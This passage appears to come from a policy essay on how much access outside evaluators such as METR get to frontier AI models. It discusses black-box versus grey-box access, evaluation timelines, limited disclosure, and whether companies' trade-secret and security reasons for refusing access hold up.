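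Companies now give outside evaluators deeper access than they used to, but mostly not to model internals. METR and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, have worked with versions of models that had few or no safeguards, and METR has tested models that companies were using only internally. Charnock and colleagues would still call this black-box access, because the evaluators saw no internals. OpenAI let METR's investigators read its agents' raw reasoning, which Brundage and colleagues count as grey-box access. The METR employee at Anthropic tested the monitoring system around the models. None of these engagements is reported to have included access to activations or gradients. Some evaluators do probe and steer private models, as Trask and colleagues noted, but they tend to have close ties to the developer.

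Evaluators may also get less time in practice than the documents indicate. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released nearly three months after the Code appeared. That doesn't prove a breach, since the 20 days are an example and Anthropic may have relied on other evaluations as well.

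Outsiders can seldom check how companies secure their models or what access evaluators get. Signatories must tell the Commission's AI Office what access their evaluators received and how their security measures meet their goal, but they don't have to publish all of this. Contracts between companies and evaluators are rarely public. Readers can't tell from a published policy whether a company runs its models in enclaves, how many people can still reach the weights, or how often it has refused an evaluator's request.

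### Trade secrets and refusals

Developers have good reasons to be careful about whom they give access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to get past them, and that one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between rivals. Confidentiality agreements also have limits, since a court could order an auditor's notes to be handed over. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report.

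Auditors can answer that other industries manage the same risks. In the United States, some senior bank examiners have to wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. An AI company's own researchers may be free to join a competitor immediately, so an evaluator bound by a similar rule could pose less risk than they do. This is a strong answer for weights, which auditors can study through approved programs without taking a copy. It is weaker for know-how, because auditors won't forget in a year how the company they audited trains its models.

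Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information. A company can refuse a request on security grounds, and the evaluator can't tell whether the reason is genuine because the details that would justify it are also secret. OpenAI allowed METR to publish fewer than a third of the raw reasoning passages METR wanted to quote, and readers can't judge whether the rest contained trade secrets.

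The companies' best defence is that outsiders can't tell an honest refusal from a dishonest one, because a company might have to describe the weakness it was worried about to prove that a request was dangerous. Wrongly granting access is also harder to undo than wrongly refusing it, since a company can't recall a stolen model the way it can repeat a poor audit. This justifies refusing to hand over a copy of the weights, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold activations from a vetted auditor who works on the company's own machines and leaves with a page of results.

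One way to test a company's security reasons for refusing access is to check whether its own staff have that access. If hundreds of its researchers can record a model's activations, the company needs a better explanation than security for refusing the same access to two auditors in a supervised room. A company that keeps the weights from everyone can more credibly refuse to give auditors the weights file. But its own researchers must then study the model through some kind of reviewed interface, and the company would have to explain why auditors could not use it too.
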